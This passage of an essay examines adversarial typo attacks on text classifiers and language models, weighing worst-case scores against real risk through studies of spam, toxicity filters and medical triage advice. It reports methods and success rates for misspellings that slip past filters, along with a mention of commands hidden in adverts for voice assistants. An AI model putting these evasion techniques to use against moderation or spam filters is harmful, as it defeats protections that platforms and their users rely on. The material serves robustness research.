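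The drop may be smaller for typos. A word has few good synonyms, and sometimes none, but a long word has hundreds of possible misspellings, many of which readers can correct immediately. Charmer's success against an undefended BERT under all five rules also suggests that typo attacks would remain more effective under stricter limits than synonym attacks did, although those rules only keep the text readable and don't restrict the attack to plausible errors.

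An equivalent test for typos would need to limit which misspellings are allowed, based on how often people make them, and separately limit how many a text contains. Morris and colleagues hint at the second limit when they say that misspellings may avoid suspicion if there are few of them. None of the attacks in this section used both limits. ANTHRO limits which spellings it uses but not how many, while the 2019 attack makes only one or two edits but treats every permitted edit as equally acceptable.

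## When does a worst-case score describe a real risk?

The worst-case score is the same whether people mistype by accident or search for a spelling that works, but the risk is different. If people only mistype by accident, the plausibility of a typo matters a lot, so "MooP" is a negligible risk to a newspaper that uses a classifier to sort its own articles. Plausibility matters very little when a person who profits from a wrong label can keep trying spellings until the classifier produces it, and "MooP" is then a serious risk.

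### When people mistype by accident

For accidental errors, the expected harm depends on how often each error occurs, how often it makes the model fail, and how much the failure costs:

$$H=N\sum_{e}P(e)\,P(\text{failure}\mid e)\,c_e$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages, $P(e)$ is the probability that a message contains error $e$, and $c_e$ is the harm from the resulting failure. A failure counts only if the typo causes it.

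Suppose a company uses a model to route five million customer messages a day. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Error | Share of messages that contain it | Chance that it causes a failure | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slip in an unimportant word | 1 in 5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary slip in a crucial word | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Bizarre typo of the kind a search might choose | 1 in 10 million | 100% | 0.5 |

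If every message could be broken by at least one bizarre misspelling, the model's worst-case accuracy is zero. But customers as a group make such a typo only once every two days, while ordinary slips cause 1,500 failures a day. If the damaging typo occurred in one message in 10,000, it alone would cause 500 failures a day.

Average-case accuracy can also be misleading. The 1,500 failures are only 0.03% of the messages, so about three-quarters of tests with 1,000 messages would find none of them. A company that handles millions of messages needs either a much larger test or one that focuses on typing errors in crucial words.

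The failures won't be evenly spread among customers. Someone who makes ten times as many typing errors as average will have roughly ten times as many misrouted messages, and you can't see this from the total.

### Typos in medical messages

The harm a failure can cause matters especially in medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models change their advice when the wording or formatting of a patient's message changes but its clinical content does not. The test covered more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*.

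The researchers used a language model to alter the messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, uncertain or colourful language, and changes to gender markers. The typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with technology. They then used four models to assess whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a lab test.

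According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models recommended self-management at home 7 to 9 percent more often when the messages were altered. Colourful language had the largest effect, and the article gives no separate figure for typos. A language model wrote the alterations, so the result doesn't show how often real patients make typos that change the advice.

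Gourabathina, the lead author, told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. The two errors would have very different values of $c_e$ in the formula, but a plain accuracy score would weight them equally.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and five language models judged clinical scenarios, some with altered tone or gender. On the unaltered scenarios, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

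Because an altered tone could change what a message implies about the patient's condition, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the four alterations, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for the physicians but fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

This time, the models tended to recommend too much care, and the alterations often strengthened that tendency. In the 2025 study, altered messages had led to less care. This difference makes it hard to predict whether typos would make a newer model recommend more care or less.

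MIT News also reports that, in follow-up work, the 2025 study's alterations didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* supports this for tone and gender, but it didn't test typos. Testing typos the same way would show whether they change a model's advice but not a physician's.

Some evidence also suggests that models can handle medical misspellings. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites a BERT-based model that recognized misspelled clinical terms earlier tools had missed. But recognizing a term is a narrower task than deciding whether a patient needs to be seen. The two studies of medical advice were experiments on existing cases, so they don't show how often typos have harmed patients.

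### When somebody searches for a spelling

When someone deliberately looks for a damaging typo, $P(e)$ no longer depends on how people type. Hardly anyone types "mooP" by accident, but an attacker who discovers that it works can use it every time. The risk then depends on whether such an attacker exists, what they want, and whether they can find the typo.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers who claim to improve security should state these things. Their criticism is mainly of work on images, where more than fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives an image at random and may change it only slightly. They looked for real situations that would impose different limits on an attacker:

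| What limits the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The result must be indistinguishable from a given original | They found no compelling example |
| The result must keep the content of a given original | Streaming a paid boxing match without triggering a copyright detector |
| The result must not arouse suspicion | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an innocent-sounding advert |
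| The result must deliver a message or perform a function | Spam and malware |
| No limit on the input | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the typo attacks described earlier start from a given text and try to preserve its meaning or label, as in the boxing example. A real attacker may have more freedom.

Spam is a long-standing example. Spammers often misspell spam-related words on purpose, and Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that identified this practice and designed a filter to withstand it. The spammers were real attackers with a real goal, so the defence made practical sense even though it didn't stop every possible misspelling.

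A spammer needs the message to reach people and still advertise the product, but doesn't have to start from any particular email. An edit budget, which limits changes to a given text, may therefore understate the spammer's options. But a filter's operator can collect the spam that gets through and train a new filter on it, so a spelling that works today may not work for long. Most worst-case tests attack a fixed model and don't account for this retraining.

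### What access does an attacker have?

HotFlip needs the model's gradients and TextBugger needs its confidence scores, but someone posting to a website usually learns only whether the post was accepted. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should assume this limited access and count the queries an attack needs.

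They tested several attacks on BERT under these conditions, using ten security-related datasets. The table shows some of the results for DeepWordBug, at the heavier of two editing levels, and for ROCKET, their own attack. ROCKET imitates simple methods that people already use, and some of its changes aren't misspellings.

| Task | DeepWordBug: success | Average queries | ROCKET: success | Average queries |
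|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.0% | 264 | 1.1% | 60 |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.0% | 182 | 6.5% | 57 |
| Unreliable news | 0.2% | 287 | 7.2% | 300 |
| Offensive tweets | 85.4% | 22 | 72.4% | 19 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 57.6% | 46 | 64.2% | 79 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 68.8% | 75 | 97.2% | 37 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates on some tasks to limited access to the model and to its high accuracy on these datasets, which was over 99% for spam. DeepWordBug normally ranks words by how much they change the model's scores, so if it gets only the label, it probably ranks most words as equally unimportant. Length may also matter, because a longer text would leave the filter more evidence after a few misspellings. DeepWordBug uses roughly one query per word, and the query counts suggest that the emails were many times longer than the tweets.

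The success rate of misspellings varied from high on film reviews to near zero on spam, so a result for one kind of text classifier may not hold for another. The low rate on spam, for example, doesn't show that a filter for offensive posts is safe. The experiments used only one model, released in 2018, and no live service.

In practice, an attacker may not get even 20 queries. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload prohibited material. An attacker who gets only one attempt can't try many typos and keep the best. But a limit on queries offers less protection if typos found on one model also work on another, as some did in the chatbot tests.

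### Does an attacker need to look human?

Chen and colleagues say that a person posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood, so they don't need to hide their changes. The paper therefore treats small edits and natural-looking text as less important than attack success, preserved meaning and a low number of queries.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey published three years earlier, takes the opposite view. It argues that edits producing invalid words are a weak way to attack a real system, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot those words. It accepts such edits only as a way to make a model more robust.

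The survey is right that looking human matters when a person checks the text before it has any effect. An editor who approves every article can correct a wrong topic label whether or not "mooP" looks suspicious, so an attacker has to fool both the model and the editor. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about cheque fraud, where a bank employee can reverse a transaction after comparing it with the image of the cheque.

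But many filters exist because nobody has time to read everything first. The survey also overstates how easily people spot such edits. Readers in the timed test missed most single typos, and most raters thought humans had written the reviews with adversarial typos.

The readers an attacker wants to reach may not mind odd spelling in an abusive post, just as people watching an illegal stream of a boxing match will put up with a badly cropped picture. Spam is different because it has to persuade its readers. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response if they look natural, but consider this less important than getting past the filter.

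An attack must still preserve the text's meaning. Chen and colleagues had people judge whether altered texts still carried the attacker's message, with a maximum score of 2. For toxic comments, DeepWordBug scored 1.45 at its lower setting and 1.03 at its higher one. The higher setting raised its success rate on offensive tweets from 56.4% to 85.4%, but some of those extra successes may have been useless to an attacker because the message was lost.

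### How often is an attacker present?

A defence that helps under attack can make a model less accurate the rest of the time. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also send unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on clean text makes this easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In the paper's example with image classifiers, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

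The same calculation works for the typo defences that Jones and colleagues tested. BERT scored 86.2% on clean text and 6.6% after an attack that could misspell every word. With robust encodings, the scores were 76.1% and 73.4%. If $a$ is the share of texts that come from attackers, the two systems are equally accurate when

$$86.2(1-a)+6.6a=76.1(1-a)+73.4a,\qquad a\approx 0.13$$

Robust encodings are therefore the better choice only if attackers write more than about 13% of the texts. At every value of $a$, either plain BERT or robust encodings do better than the typo corrector, which scores 78.2% and 35.3%.

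This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that honest users make no typos. Accidental typos would lower BERT's 86.2%, so the defence would be the better choice at a smaller share of attacks. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the balance can shift either way. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam message through, so a spam filter's operator may reject a defence that causes more errors on ordinary mail.

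### Do random errors predict adversarial ones?

It would be useful if random errors predicted the worst case, because they are much easier to measure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports such a link for images.

An image is a list of $n$ numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number, with a typical size of $\sigma$. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. If noise causes errors at a rate of $\mu$, the distance $d$ from the original image to the nearest error is

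$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. A small colour image with 3,072 numbers typically moves about 5.54 when noise is added, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. An attacker can therefore succeed with a tiny change even though large random changes rarely cause errors.

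Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was close for most of their test images, even though the boundaries of real image classifiers aren't flat. They conclude that small adversarial changes are no surprise, given how often the models fail on noisy images.

Ford and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't establish the same link for text. The formula also has no direct equivalent for typos. A chosen typo and a random one can both be a single edit from the original, so the attacker's advantage doesn't come from finding a much closer error. The attacker's success rate can also vary widely for the same average failure rate, as the earlier example with 200 edits showed.

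The training experiments also suggest that random and adversarial failures are less closely related for typos than for image noise. Ford and colleagues found that training image classifiers on random noise moderately improved their resistance to attacks. In text, training on random typos gave little protection against HotFlip or the attack that could misspell every word. But neither text experiment was designed to measure this relationship.

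One part of the argument does apply to spelling. If a model fails on a random typo that an attack is allowed to make, the attacker can use that typo too.

### Uses for an implausible typo

Gilmer and colleagues say that errors found by an attack are still errors and worth removing if possible. Chen and colleagues also see uses for adversarial texts outside security, such as explaining a model's decisions and providing extra training data.

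An implausible typo can show which words a model depends on, such as "much" in the maths problems. A tester could then try likely slips in those words, like "mcuh", and measure how often they cause failures. These failure rates, together with data on how often people make those slips, would give the probabilities in the expected-harm formula.

An exact worst-case score also gives a minimum for a model's accuracy, but its accuracy in real use may be far higher. If the company with five million messages a day had a model with the 71.3% accuracy that robust encodings guaranteed, more than 1.4 million messages could fail without violating the guarantee, compared with the 1,500 failures that ordinary slips cause in the example.

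A score from an ordinary search gives no such guarantee. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 defences for image classifiers were less robust than first reported. They suggest checking whether a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, which would mean the stronger attack wasn't working properly. In Sun and colleagues' test of BERT, typos in random words eventually did more damage than typos in the most influential words, which is a similar warning sign.

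Worst-case tests are also good at exposing a defence that works only when typos follow the rules it assumes, as Charmer did with robust encodings. Many of Charmer's typos may have been implausible, but its success with last letters showed that the next step was to look there for ordinary typing errors that get past the defence.
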